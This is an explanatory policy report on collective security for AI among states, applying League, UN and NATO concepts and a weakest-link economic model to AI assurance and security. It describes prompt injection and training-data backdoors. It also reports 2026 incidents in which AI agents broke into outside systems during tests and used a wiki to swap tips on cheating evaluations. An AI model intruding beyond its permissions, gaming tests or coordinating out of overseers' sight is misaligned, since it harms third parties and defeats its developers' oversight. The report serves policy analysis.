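# Collective security for AI systems among states, and the weakest-link problem

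## What AI assurance, AI security and collective security mean

Collective security for AI is the proposal that states should test and protect advanced AI systems together, under shared rules, instead of leaving this to each company or government. A few companies, most of them in the United States and China, build the most capable systems. Many other governments buy these systems, run public services on them, and could be harmed if one fails or is stolen. The term "assurance" came from accountancy by way of engineering, while "collective security" and "collective defence" came from international relations, where they refer to two different promises. People who write about AI often use the last two terms interchangeably, which makes it unclear what the parties owe each other.

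### Models and weights

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a system as frontier if its performance on a broad set of capability tests is no more than a year behind the best. A model can therefore drop out of the category without changing, because other models improve. The paper defines the frontier by capability rather than by computing power or money spent because capability bears more directly on risk.

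Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. They are expensive to produce and are stored as files. Anyone who copies the files can run the model on their own machines and retrain it to remove its developer's safeguards. Most frontier developers keep their weights private and sell access over the internet. These models are called closed-weight. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model, so nobody needs to steal them.

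### Why a well-tested model can still be insecure

The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) divides assurance into measuring how a system functions, evaluating the results against a benchmark or standard, and communicating the findings to people who need them. In this report, AI assurance means evidence, from testing and inspection, that an AI system does what its maker claims and stays within stated limits.

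Such evidence varies a good deal in strength. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) notes that it can come from the developer, the organisation that deploys the system or an outside firm. Brundage and colleagues propose four grades for outside audits. At the lower grades, auditors rely on what the company tells them, while at the highest they can rule out deception that would affect the result. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged that the top two grades were not yet feasible, so a government reading an audit report at that time had to trust the company for some of the report's content.

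AI security means protecting AI systems from theft, tampering and misuse, and protecting others from harm done through or by those systems. It includes ordinary computer security and some newer problems. *Establishing the shared foundations for collective AI security* (2026), a post on the OECD's AI site, describes several of the newer ones, including prompt injection and poisoning. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a document or web page, and an AI system that reads the page carries them out. In poisoning, an attacker plants material in the training data. In 2025 work cited by the post, the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that as few as 250 malicious documents could be enough to plant a hidden behaviour (a "backdoor") in models of very different sizes.

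An AI system can be well assured but still insecure. Suppose a tax authority uses a closed-weight model to pick out returns for inspection. The developer and an outside laboratory have tested the model for months, published its error rates, and found that it stays within them. If an intruder then copies the weights, the test results are still true and the tax authority still gets dependable answers, but the intruder now has the same model.

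In the reverse case, the developer keeps the weights on isolated machines and no unauthorised person gets near them, but nobody tested the model on self-employed people, and it flags thousands of honest returns. The model is unfit for the job despite excellent security. Brundage and colleagues therefore list unintended behaviour and information security as separate categories of risk that each need their own audit work.

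Assurance and security overlap in places. Poisoning a model is a security failure that leads to bad behaviour, but the behaviour may appear only when someone supplies the trigger, in which case ordinary testing misses it. A test result also describes only the model that was tested, so if someone alters the weights afterwards, the certificate does not cover the altered model. This may be why the UK's 2024 guidance treats secure data and systems as a baseline requirement for assurance.

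Assurance and security can also conflict, because the access that testers need can give attackers a way in. The UK government found that firms may withhold information from their auditors partly because they fear that oversharing would put their systems at risk. Brundage and colleagues suggest borrowing methods from other industries, such as showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, on the company's premises, under a strict confidentiality agreement. That might satisfy a company dealing with a private auditor, but it seems less likely to if the auditor works for a foreign government.

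### Collective security and collective defence

The idea of collective security is older than the term, which dates from the 1930s. In a history of the League of Nations, Sharp (2013) identifies two commitments that members make. They renounce force in disputes with each other, and they promise to use force, as a last resort, against any member that breaks the first commitment. Collective defence, by contrast, protects members against states or organisations outside the group. *Collective security*, a chapter in the legal textbook *War, Aggression and Self-Defence* (2005), calls a collective security treaty "introverted" and a collective self-defence treaty "extroverted".

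The second difference in the textbook is who decides. In collective security, members act on an authoritative decision by an organ of the international community, whereas states acting in self-defence, alone or together, use their own discretion.

The League of Nations never fully met the requirement for an authoritative decision. Woodrow Wilson's first draft of its Covenant would have put any offender automatically at war with all the other members. His secretary of state, Robert Lansing, pointed out that only Congress could take the United States into a war, and Wilson redrafted it. Under Article 16 of the Covenant, a member that went to war in breach of its undertakings counted as having committed an act of war against all the others, but, as Sharp explains, each government could now choose its own response. Members did undertake to cut off trade and finance immediately, but the League's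 Council could only make recommendations about military force.

Chapter VII of the United Nations Charter was an attempt to close the gap. Under Article 39, the Security Council determines whether there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. It may then order measures short of force, such as breaking off economic relations and communications (Article 41), or take military action (Article 42). Members carry out its decisions under Article 48. Article 51 preserves the right of individual or collective self-defence until the Council has taken the necessary measures.

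That right is the legal basis for NATO. Under Article 5 of the *North Atlantic Treaty*, the parties agree to treat an armed attack on one of them in Europe or North America as an attack on all, and each agrees to assist by taking "such action as it deems necessary". This wording is deliberately vague because, according to NATO's *Collective defence and Article 5*, the European negotiators wanted American forces to deploy automatically and the United States would not promise it. The duty arises only if an ally has suffered an armed attack and asks for help or consents to it. The allies have invoked the article once, after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and then agreed on eight measures, beginning with intelligence-sharing.

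Article 3, which is less famous, also requires the parties to maintain and develop their capacity to resist attack. This duty applies in peacetime and is the closest the treaty comes to a minimum standard of protection, though it sets no figure or test.

Real treaties blur the textbook distinction between collective security and collective defence. Article 17 of the Covenant extended the League's sanctions to an outsider that refused to accept the obligations of membership for the purposes of a dispute and then went to war against a member, so the original collective security system included some collective defence. In *The Illusions of Collective Security*, an essay from the 1990s, Lagon divides collective defence into two kinds: arrangements against an enemy the members have already identified, like NATO during the Cold War, and arrangements against any enemy that might emerge. He still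 sees the greatest difference as the one between collective security and both kinds of collective defence, because an aggressor inside the group poses a different problem from one outside it.

The term "collective security" was already used loosely in the 1950s. *Collective Security* (1954), an academic article, noted that the term first meant the League's kind of system but had come to cover NATO as well. Something similar has happened with AI. The OECD post has "collective AI security" in its title and recommends shared benchmarks, channels for reporting vulnerabilities, common reference points for secure design and regular talks between governments and companies. These measures may be worth having, but none of them obliges anyone to act against a rule-breaker or come to a victim's aid.

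From here on, collective security means that all members commit to acting against any member that breaks the rules, and collective defence means that members commit to helping each other against outsiders. Acting against a member need not involve armed force. Article 16 of the League of Nations Covenant put cutting trade and financial ties before military action, and for AI the obvious equivalents would be cutting off chips, models or computing services.

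Three other kinds of club are easy to confuse with these:

- **An intelligence-sharing group**, such as the Five Eyes (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States), passes information among its members. A member that learns of an attack on another may be expected to give warning, but sharing the warning does not in itself commit anyone to do anything further.
- **An export-control group**, such as the Wassenaar Arrangement for arms and dual-use technology, agrees on what its members should restrict. Each government then decides on its own licences.
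- **A standards network** works on common methods of measurement. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which links national AI institutes, is the main example here. If a member ignores the method, the others lose comparability, and that is roughly the whole of the sanction.

A collective security arrangement would need good intelligence to detect a breach, agreed methods to prove it, and trade controls to punish it.

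### Who would belong, and who would be bound

All these arrangements are between states, but nearly all developers of frontier models are companies. Developers train the models or substantially extend what existing ones can do. A home state has legal power over a developer and, if its laws allow, can order an inspection, refuse an export licence or block a release. A dependent government relies on AI built by companies, often under another state's law. These categories overlap, since the United States is home to several leading developers and is also a large customer of theirs. Most NATO members have dependent governments. Under NATO's revised AI strategy, the alliance looks to allied industry and the wider private sector for much of the AI it needs, and plans to test that AI at a set of facilities across the alliance.

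The fourth sort is the public testing institute. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation have tested models before release, and Brundage and colleagues report that the institutes found safety problems that the developers then fixed. Such an institute produces assurance, but whether it can stop anything depends on the powers its government gives it.

### Three cases

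The definitions are less clear when applied to AI, so the examples below test them on events that might happen. In these examples, A and B are the members of an arrangement, and C is a state outside it.

**A company in A causes harm in B.** Suppose the company's AI agent breaks into B's hospital computers, and nobody in A's government ordered it or knew. Collective defence fits poorly because members promise to help each other against outsiders, and A is a member. (Article 5 would be even less applicable to harm that stayed entirely inside A, since NATO excludes events with no international element.) Collective security fits better, but only if the rules make A answerable for its companies. The League's sanctions applied to a *member* that went to war, not to a company. If A had promised to stop companies under its law from releasing agents that fail an agreed test, the company's failure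 could put A in breach, and the other members would have grounds to act. Without such a rule, B could complain and perhaps sue.

**C steals a model from a company in A.** This is the natural case for collective defence, though it still presents difficulties. NATO leaders have stated that significant cyberattacks may amount to an armed attack, which the allies judge case by case. But copying a file destroys nothing, so it looks more like espionage, which states have generally tolerated without calling it war. A must also ask for help, and it may not know about the theft if the company has missed it or kept quiet. Help after the theft does not achieve much, because allies cannot reverse the copying of the weights as they could an invasion. Most of the value would have to come from protection beforehand, along the lines of Article 3.

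That brings in collective security in another way. If state A had promised to hold its developers to a minimum standard and failed to do so, it is both a victim and a rule-breaker. State B might owe A assistance and have grounds for sanctions against it at the same time.

**A lets its company sell access to C.** The sale is neither an attack nor a theft, so collective defence does not apply until C uses the model against somebody. Whether collective security applies depends on what A promised. If the members agreed to keep such models from C, the sale is a breach, and the League offers a precedent for a strong response. Under Article 16, members undertook to end their own dealings with the offender and to prevent dealings between its nationals and those of any other state, member or not. If each member kept the right to decide its own licences, as in an export-control group, the sale is not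 a breach, though the others can complain. What A's company sold also matters, because it can switch off access that runs through its own servers, but nobody can recall a copy of the weights. A's company might also sell to a permitted buyer in B who secretly passes the access on to C. This is called diversion, and A may have kept every rule it signed.

In two of these cases the problem starts among the members, and the theft may also start there, with a badly guarded laboratory. An arrangement that copied only Article 5 would not cover most of these problems. One that copied Article 16 would be closer to what is needed, provided the home state's obligations to the others on behalf of its companies had first been written down.

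Whether governments need any such arrangement depends on three questions. The first is whether one company or state can do the testing and guarding alone. The OECD post asserts that no single country, company or institution can, but the answer may differ from one risk to another. The second is whether the least protected member sets the level of safety for everyone, as in the weakest-link model, or whether a strong member can make up for a careless one. The third is whether dependent governments will cooperate with each other when the systems they rely on belong to companies that most of them have no power to command.

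## Can one company or one state secure AI alone?

The argument that nobody can secure AI alone has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Harm from an AI system can fall outside the state that hosts its developer.
2. No single actor controls every point where the harm can start.
3. Those who control the other points do less than the victim needs.
4. Going alone therefore leaves a risk that only joint action can reduce.

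Politicians usually give a shorter version. Singapore joined a call for international oversight of frontier AI in September 2026, and The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* quotes its prime minister, Lawrence Wong, as saying that because the risks cross borders, "effective safeguards will require international cooperation". This goes straight from the first premise to the conclusion, but the argument also needs premises 2 and 3. If a factory pollutes a river that flows into the next country, the upstream government can fix the problem by itself. Joint action is necessary only if that government does not control all the factories, or does not care enough about the people downstream.

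Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues (2024) point out in *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* that frontier companies draw their talent, chips, cloud services, software and money from many countries. They call the common American belief in a large US lead "too complacent". They want the United States to build a coalition to assess AI threats and defend against them, limited to states that are both willing and able to contribute.

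The conclusion also depends on an unstated assumption that joint action would change how the others behave without creating more risk than it removes. Much of the disagreement is about this assumption.

### Whose models, whose harm

In 2026 several American companies found that their models had entered other people's computer systems, mostly during tests. The companies had not intended it. A dash in the table marks a detail missing from the press accounts.

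| Developer | Who was harmed | State | When it happened | Victim told | Public told |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Medicare statistics portal | Australia | 18 June | 10 September | 24 September |
| OpenAI | Hugging Face | United States | mid-July | 20 July | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI |
| Anthropic | three organisations | — | from April | 27 July (one not yet reached by 30 July) | 30 July |
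| Meta | one organisation | — | — | — | August |
| Google | three companies | — | May | — | — |

The Medicare case is the clearest example of harm crossing a border. An internal OpenAI agent, running without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, was researching public medical spending when it opened non-public files on a portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the national health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses documents that the Australian government released in November to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia's address for tip-offs from the public. Staff found the email the next afternoon, confirmed the weakness on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office learned of the incident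 on 19 September, three months after the break-in.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 24 September. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that he criticised OpenAI's delay and said investigators would also ask why the government's own systems had missed the intrusion. A parliamentary inquiry took evidence in Sydney on 6 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* reports that OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, declined to appear and sent his chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, who apologised. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Kwon also agreed Australia might not have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email.

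The damage seems to have been small. OpenAI says the agent obtained aggregate statistics and internal file names, and reports finding no evidence of access to patient records. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor" in Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

In the intrusion at Hugging Face, a US company that hosts AI models and datasets, the developer of the model responsible and the victim were in the same state. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the company detected the intrusion itself, removed the intruder and reported the matter to law enforcement. When it published this account on 16 July, it still did not know whose model was responsible. OpenAI had been testing its models' hacking ability internally. It connected the intrusion to these tests on 20 July and told Hugging Face that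 day, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

Some of the harm may have spread abroad, though the evidence is thin. Hugging Face advised its users to replace their access tokens, and OpenAI (2026) found that its models had also got into accounts on four other services.

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Hamit, 2026) reports that on 24 July Anthropic found that three of its models had entered the systems of three organisations. In the worst case, a model reached a database holding several hundred rows of a company's data. Two of the organisations had noticed nothing until Anthropic contacted them, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third when it announced the breaches. Anthropic did not name the organisations (Financial Express, *How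 Anthropic’s Claude AI ‘gained unauthorised access’ to 3 organisations*), so outsiders cannot tell whether the harm reached beyond the United States.

Nairametrics' *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations after rogue AI agent incidents* (2026) reports only that a Meta model hacked an outside organisation during a security test, and that Meta blamed a misconfiguration.

The evidence on Google is weaker still. *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, a Ukrainian news item from bzh.life about the Medicare breach, mentions that Google's Gemini entered the systems of three real companies during a test in May. It calls this the first known case of its kind, which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's April date.

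A second example of harm abroad comes from a German-language programming wiki. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that OpenAI's agents spent about two months using the site as a message board to swap tips on cheating in tests. Independent researchers counted more than 15,000 edits by AI agents, and the site's moderators were deleting pages in June. OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it.

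Premise 1 is only that harm *can* fall outside the home state, so the Medicare case is enough to establish it. How often this happens and how bad it could get are much less clear. *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (TechSpot, 2026) reports that OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of unwanted activity by its agents as of 26 September, but the total does not separate American victims from foreign ones.

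### Who controls the places where harm starts

Even a single incident usually involves several organisations. OpenAI controlled the agent that entered the Medicare portal, while Australia controlled the portal, an ageing system. The responsible minister has since asked for its data to be moved to a better-protected site. Anthropic's tests went wrong because of a misconfiguration involving an outside testing partner, Irregular. OpenAI's test environment contained another company's software, which had an unreported flaw.

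A company can guard its own computers well and still lose data through software it shares with others. In *Securing Intelligence*, Nguyen describes a 2025 breach at Salesloft–Drift, a service connected to companies' Salesforce systems, that compromised data from more than 700 companies. Training data is even less under any one company's control, since anyone who publishes on the web could try to poison it.

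All this makes premise 2 true, but it is true of most things. For example, no single actor controls every point where a house fire can start. One actor can still prevent the harm if it controls a point that all the harm must pass through. OpenAI controlled such a point in the Medicare breach, since the portal's age would not have mattered that day if OpenAI had kept its agent away from it. But no company has that control over AI accidents in general, because stopping OpenAI's agents does not stop Anthropic's or Meta's. Premise 2 is therefore much stronger as a claim about many developers than as a claim about the steps in one accident.

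The evidence for premise 3, that the others do too little, is strongest in OpenAI's case. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that an internal team saw agents using the internet without permission about a month before a monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June. On-call staff decided the test did not need to stop. The Hugging Face break-in happened about two weeks later.

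OpenAI then had the Medicare incident on file for at least 29 days before it emailed Australia. Kwon told the inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. Australia bore the risk of that delay and had no say in it. Waiting would have been reasonable if the accident had affected only OpenAI.

Nolan reports that no US legislation required OpenAI to disclose incidents like the one on the wiki. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to report serious incidents within 15 days, or two days for the most severe, but this may not have covered the wiki either. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that the deadlines in the EU code of practice apply to security breaches and serious harm, and that a wiki full of agents does not clearly fall into either category.

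Other disclosures have been better. Anthropic notified the affected organisations three days after it discovered what its models had done, though the earliest incident was by then about three months old. OpenAI has also changed its practice. It told the government of New South Wales about a later hack within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*.

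Australia was responsible for some of the shortfall and can fix that part without anyone else's help. Its systems failed to detect the intrusion, its staff took a day and a half to find the email, and the warning took nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

### The case for acting alone

Every company in these incidents is American, so one American law could require them all to isolate their tests and promptly notify victims in any country. That law would have applied to the Medicare portal, Hugging Face and the other incidents without a treaty. A home state already has inspectors, courts and the power to fine, while an international body would have to rely on states for them. This is an objection to premise 2, because even if no one controls every point, one government has legal power over the developers behind all the incidents described here.

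This seems right as far as it goes, and it means that securing AI alone is a very different prospect for the United States than for Australia. The United States could probably prevent most accidents caused by American models if it chose to, but other countries cannot make that choice for it. According to Nolan, two members of Congress asked OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach whether it knew of similar cases, and one of them says the company refused to answer. The European Commission confirmed that it had received a report about the wiki.

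A home state may also have reasons to hold back on regulation. Nguyen reports that some executives expect stricter safeguards to help less constrained competitors, particularly in China. He disagrees, arguing that security builds the trust AI needs for wide adoption. But a government that accepts the executives' view will regulate less than foreign victims would like (premise 3).

American law also has little power over developers in other countries. Zelikow and colleagues thought in December 2024 that the best open-weight model might already be Chinese.

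A dependent government could instead try to act alone. Australia intends to pass national AI laws early in 2027, according to the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference*. It could make incident reporting a condition of doing business there, and Kwon said OpenAI would support mandatory reporting. This might work well on companies that want Australian customers, but it would be harder to enforce against a developer with no Australian business. The agent that entered the Medicare portal was also an internal model that OpenAI had not released anywhere.

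Some Australian experts in SBS's *'Literally terrifying'* want the country to have more control of its own AI. A domestic model could help Australia find weaknesses in its systems, but it would not have contained OpenAI's agent.

Potential victims can also protect themselves. Hugging Face caught and stopped an intrusion by some of the most capable AI models before it knew where they came from. Kwon suggested that Australian organisations should invest more in protecting their websites, which is good advice, although he was poorly placed to give it. Better-protected targets reduce the risk without any joint action, which counts against the word "only" in the conclusion. But Hugging Face is an AI company with its own security team. Two of the organisations that Anthropic's models entered did not notice, and neither did Services Australia.

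Companies have a good case for guarding their model weights on their own. They can keep a closed-weight model on a small number of machines, which gives a thief fewer places to try. This considerably weakens premise 2 for theft, although it is unclear how much protection would stop a capable state. Guarding weights does not help with the incidents of 2026, where the harm came from what the models did while their developers or a partner were running them.

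Another objection is that every partner adds exposure. Suppose each partner has a 2% chance of leaking a given secret in a year, independently of the others. With ten partners, the chance that at least one leaks it is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. Anthropic's experience with Irregular suggests that even a specialist firm can add a weakness. So even if the premises are true, the assumption that joint action reduces risk overall may be wrong.

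This objection is serious when the plan is to give ten governments access to model weights or the most sensitive test results, but it has little force when the partners share only warnings. OpenAI did not need to hand over any part of its model to tell Australia that an agent had been in the Medicare portal.

Joint action is also slow, and some of the fastest improvements of 2026 involved no negotiation between governments. Anthropic found its three incidents three days after OpenAI's public statement about Hugging Face. By 17 September, OpenAI had published six reports under a voluntary disclosure framework (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). OpenAI took 84 days to notify a government in Australia in the Medicare case, but less than two days in the New South Wales case. Meanwhile, governments were still calling on each other,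 in the declaration that Singapore joined, to explore creating an institution.

A company can drop a voluntary practice as quickly as it adopts one, and OpenAI adopted this one under heavy public pressure. An agreement between governments might take years to negotiate but still work within hours, if it sets a deadline and names a person in each government who must answer the phone. That would have helped in September, when OpenAI wrote to a general inbox.

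### Information, standards and a duty to help

Shared information, shared standards and a duty to help are separate proposals, though supporters of joint action often present them as one. A government could agree to share information and refuse the other two, and the incidents do not support all three equally.

The evidence is strongest for sharing information. On 16 July, only OpenAI had the records Hugging Face needed to learn whose models had attacked it. Services Australia and two of Anthropic's three victims did not know that anything had happened. In each case the developer held information that the victim needed, and passing it on took little effort. The effect of disclosure on Anthropic's search suggests that disclosure also helps other developers find their own failures.

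However, a state may want to learn about others' incidents without disclosing its own. Information Age reports that Services Australia's security chief planned to seek OpenAI's agreement to publish nothing about the Medicare breach without mutual consent. Agencies within a government can also fail to share information with each other. Services Australia had not involved Australia's AI Safety Institute until a minister's office asked about it on 19 September, and part of the office's concern was that people would ask when the institute had been told.

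Shared standards would go further, because they could prevent incidents as well as get them reported. Anthropic and Meta both blamed misconfigured tests, so an obvious standard would be a common rule on isolating tests. But all the developers in these cases are under American law, so an American standard would cover them. The argument for an international standard therefore depends on developers in other states, or on doubt that the United States will set its own standard high enough.

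A more basic problem for reporting standards is that people do not agree on what counts as an incident. After the wiki affair, OpenAI said the industry had no clear standard for reporting unintended behaviour during training, testing and use, according to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*. Without such a standard, two governments could promise to share all serious incidents and still disagree about whether 15,000 edits to a wiki qualify.

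A duty to help would place the greatest burden on states, and the events of 2026 support it the least. Australia's own signals intelligence agency worked with Services Australia to respond to the breach, and OpenAI offered a briefing and supporting evidence. Nothing in the published timeline suggests that Australia was waiting for help from an ally.

Hugging Face did need help when it tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked the work. It turned to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, which it could run on its own machines. A duty to give victims emergency access to a capable model would have helped. But that duty would have fallen on companies, so a treaty between states would achieve it only if the developers' home states then imposed it on them.

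The stronger reasons for a duty to help concern deliberate attacks. Zelikow and colleagues worry mainly about what hostile states and other malicious actors might do with the most advanced models, and they want allies to prepare countermeasures. A state under such an attack could not expect the attacker to explain what had happened, so it would have much more use for its allies' help than Australia did.

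## The weakest-link model

Whether one careless member can undo the work of careful ones depends on how their efforts combine. The economist Jack Hirshleifer set out three possibilities in his 1983 paper "From weakest-link to best-shot". His main example was Anarchia, a low-lying island where each inhabitant can build a dike along their own stretch of coast. As Brooks explains in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*, everyone's protection equals the height of the lowest dike, because once the sea gets over that one it floods the whole island. An islander who builds higher than the neighbours gains no extra protection.

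### Three rules for combining effort

Protection from the flood is a public good, meaning that everyone on the island has it, whoever contributed to it. Member i contributes xᵢ, and all the members end up with the same level of protection, X. The table shows Hirshleifer's three rules for calculating X from the contributions, with an example in which three members contribute 5, 2 and 1.

| Rule | Formula | Level in the example | If the largest contributor adds 1 | If the smallest contributor adds 1 |
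|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest link | X = min(x₁, …, xₙ) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Total effort | X = x₁ + … + xₙ | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| Best shot | X = max(x₁, …, xₙ) | 5 | 6 | 5 |

Varian (2004), in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, illustrates the rules with city walls. If the strength of a single wall depends on all the work that went into it, the rule is total effort. If the wall varies in height and the enemy comes over at the lowest point, the rule is weakest link. If the city has several walls and only the highest one matters, the rule is best shot.

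Under total effort, a member can do nothing and still benefit from the protection the others provide. This doesn't work under the weakest-link rule, because nobody is protected if one member does nothing. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, expected free riding to be lowest with a weakest link and highest with a best shot, and the results of their laboratory experiments matched this prediction. But members of a weakest-link group can still end up with too little protection.

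### Three states with different needs

Suppose three states share a weakest-link good. Each gains a·X − X²/2 from the shared level of protection X and loses 1 for each unit of its own effort. The number a, which reflects how much a state cares about protection, is 10 for a keen state, 7 for a middling one and 4 for a reluctant one. A little more protection is worth a − X per unit, so a state wants more until a − X falls to 1, the amount it loses per unit of effort. The keen state therefore wants a level of 9, the middling state 6 and the reluctant state 3.

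Now suppose all three states are at 2. For the reluctant state, protection at that level is worth 2 per unit and costs 1. If it cut its effort, the level would fall and it would lose more than it saved. If it alone raised its effort, the level would stay at 2 and the extra money would be wasted. The same is true of the other two states, so a common level of 2 is an equilibrium, meaning that no state can gain by changing only its own effort. Every other common level from 0 to 3 is an equilibrium too. Above 3, the reluctant state saves more by cutting back than it loses. *Weak links, good shots and other public good games* (Cornes and Hartley, 2007) proves the general result that any common level is an equilibrium if it is no higher than the lowest level any member prefers.

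The group might therefore get stuck below 3, even though all three states prefer 3. Their combined gain after costs is 16.5 at level 1 and 40.5 at level 3. No state has to make a sacrifice to move from 1 to 3, but each has to trust the others to move as well.

Hirshleifer thought members would settle on the best equilibrium. Varian gives a reason to expect this in a two-member game where the second member sees the first's contribution before choosing its own. The best equilibrium is then the only one, because the first member knows that the second will match its contribution, up to the level the second prefers. Cornes and Hartley are less confident, since experiments have not supported the idea that players settle on the best equilibrium. *Smart contracts and reaction-function games* (2025) proposes that players bind themselves in advance to match the lowest contribution, which removes their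 risk of contributing more than the others.

Even if trust is perfect, the states will stop at X = 3, which is too low for the group. Their joint gain after costs, 18X − 1.5X², is highest at X = 6. The table shows how each state does.

| State | a | Level it wants | Net gain at 3 | Net gain at 6 | Net gain at 6 if the keen state pays the reluctant state 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keen | 10 | 9 | 22.5 | 36 | 31 |
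| Middling | 7 | 6 | 13.5 | 18 | 18 |
| Reluctant | 4 | 3 | 4.5 | 0 | 5 |
| Total | | | 40.5 | 54 | 54 |

Moving from 3 to 6 lowers the reluctant state's payoff by 4.5 and raises the combined payoff of the other two by 18. They can pay the reluctant state more than 4.5 and still gain. If the keen state pays it 5, for example, all three are better off than at 3.

Deciding who pays is harder. The keen and reluctant states would choose a level of 6 even if they made a deal without the middling state, because 6 is halfway between the 9 and 3 that they want. The middling state would then get its favourite level without paying, so it has no reason to contribute.

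Although no state can free ride on effort in this game, the keen state could also try to free ride on the payment by leaving the other two to make a deal. They would settle on a level of 4.5, and the keen state would gain 30.375 without paying anybody. It gains 36 at a level of 6, so it will pay up to 5.625 to keep the three-way deal. The reluctant state needs a payment of at least 4.5, so the deal can work, but only within a narrow range of payments.

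In *Public good agreements under the weakest-link technology*, Caparrós and Finus (2016) study when such agreements are stable. They set aside the problem of trust by assuming that members reach the best equilibrium available to them. If members are identical, they don't need an agreement, because they already want the same level. If members differ and cannot pay each other, no stable agreement raises the level, because the member who wants the least would have to join and does better by staying out. If payments are possible, at least one stable agreement raises the level.

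Their proofs assume that extra protection always brings a member some benefit before costs. The reluctant state in the example doesn't meet this assumption, since its benefit before costs peaks at 8 when X = 4 and falls to 6 when X = 6. A government's benefit might fall in this way if a higher security standard required more intrusive inspections. The example's arithmetic still works, but the general theorem doesn't guarantee the result.

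### Which member sets the level

In the example, effort costs every state the same. Varian lets both costs and benefits vary, and finds that the level of security depends on the ratio of benefit to cost. Under total effort, the member with the highest ratio sets the level and everyone else free rides, while with a weakest link, the member with the lowest ratio sets it. The member who holds the others back may therefore care a lot about security but find it unusually expensive.

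For example, suppose two members share a system that works with probability x/(1 + x), where x is the effective level of effort. A working system is worth 100 to each of them. Effort costs one member 1 per unit and the other 4. Acting alone, the low-cost member would choose an effort of 9, which makes the system 90% reliable, and the high-cost member would choose 4, which makes it 80% reliable.

Under total effort, the low-cost member supplies all 9 units of effort and reliability is 90%. With a weakest link, each member supplies 4 units and reliability is 80%. If they chose the effort levels that were best for them jointly, reliability would reach about 93% under total effort but only 84% with a weakest link. Cooperation achieves lower reliability in the weakest-link case because every improvement requires more effort from both members.

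Adding members also has opposite effects under the two rules if their costs vary at random. A bigger group is more likely to contain someone with very low costs, who raises reliability for everyone under total effort, and someone with very high costs, who lowers it under the weakest-link rule. If the members are all identical, their number doesn't affect the weakest link.

The same thing happens when a fourth state with a = 2 is added to the three-state example. It wants a level of 1, so the best equilibrium falls from 3 to 1, and the original three states gain a total of 16.5 instead of 40.5. Leaving the fourth state out of the treaty doesn't help if it still owns a stretch of the coast. For a similar reason, *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) argues that it would not be enough to secure networks of interacting AI agents if only the major companies complied.

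Varian also considers legal liability. Under strict liability, a member pays for the harm when the system fails, even if that member was careful. This can work under total effort, where only one member needs to act. It is inadequate with a weakest link, because every member needs to take care, and a member who expects full compensation has little reason to. A negligence rule works better, in which a court sets a standard of due care at the level that is best for the members jointly, and only those who fall short of it have to pay. Each member's best choice is then to meet the standard if the others do. The standard also gives members a common level to aim for, when they might otherwise settle on a lower one.

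Under a negligence rule, the reluctant state would bear the cost, unlike with the payment in the earlier example. Suppose it had to compensate the other two for any loss caused by its falling short of 6. It would choose 6 and end up with a net gain of 0 instead of 4.5. Unlike a company, which has to accept a court's ruling, a state in this position would probably refuse to sign the treaty.

### When effort above the minimum still counts

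The strict minimum is an extreme case. In 1993 the economist Richard Cornes discussed milder "weaker-link" goods, where effort above the minimum still does some good. Arce and Sandler (2001), in *Transnational public goods*, define these as goods where the smallest contribution has the largest marginal effect, the second smallest the next largest, and so on. One of their examples is pest control, where a country that does more than its neighbours still benefits somewhat from the extra effort. They suspect the milder version fits most problems between states better than the strict minimum.

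Cornes and Hartley use a formula that covers the whole range:

X = (b₁x₁^ρ + … + bₙxₙ^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The b's are weights, and ρ controls how much the low contributions dominate. At ρ = 1 the formula is a weighted sum. As ρ falls towards minus infinity, X approaches the lowest contribution.

Suppose two members have weights of ½ each and contribute 9 and 3. At ρ = −1 the shared level is 4.5. An extra unit from the stronger member raises it to about 4.6, while an extra unit from the weaker member raises it to about 5.5. At ρ = −5 the original contributions give 3.4, which is close to the strict minimum of 3.

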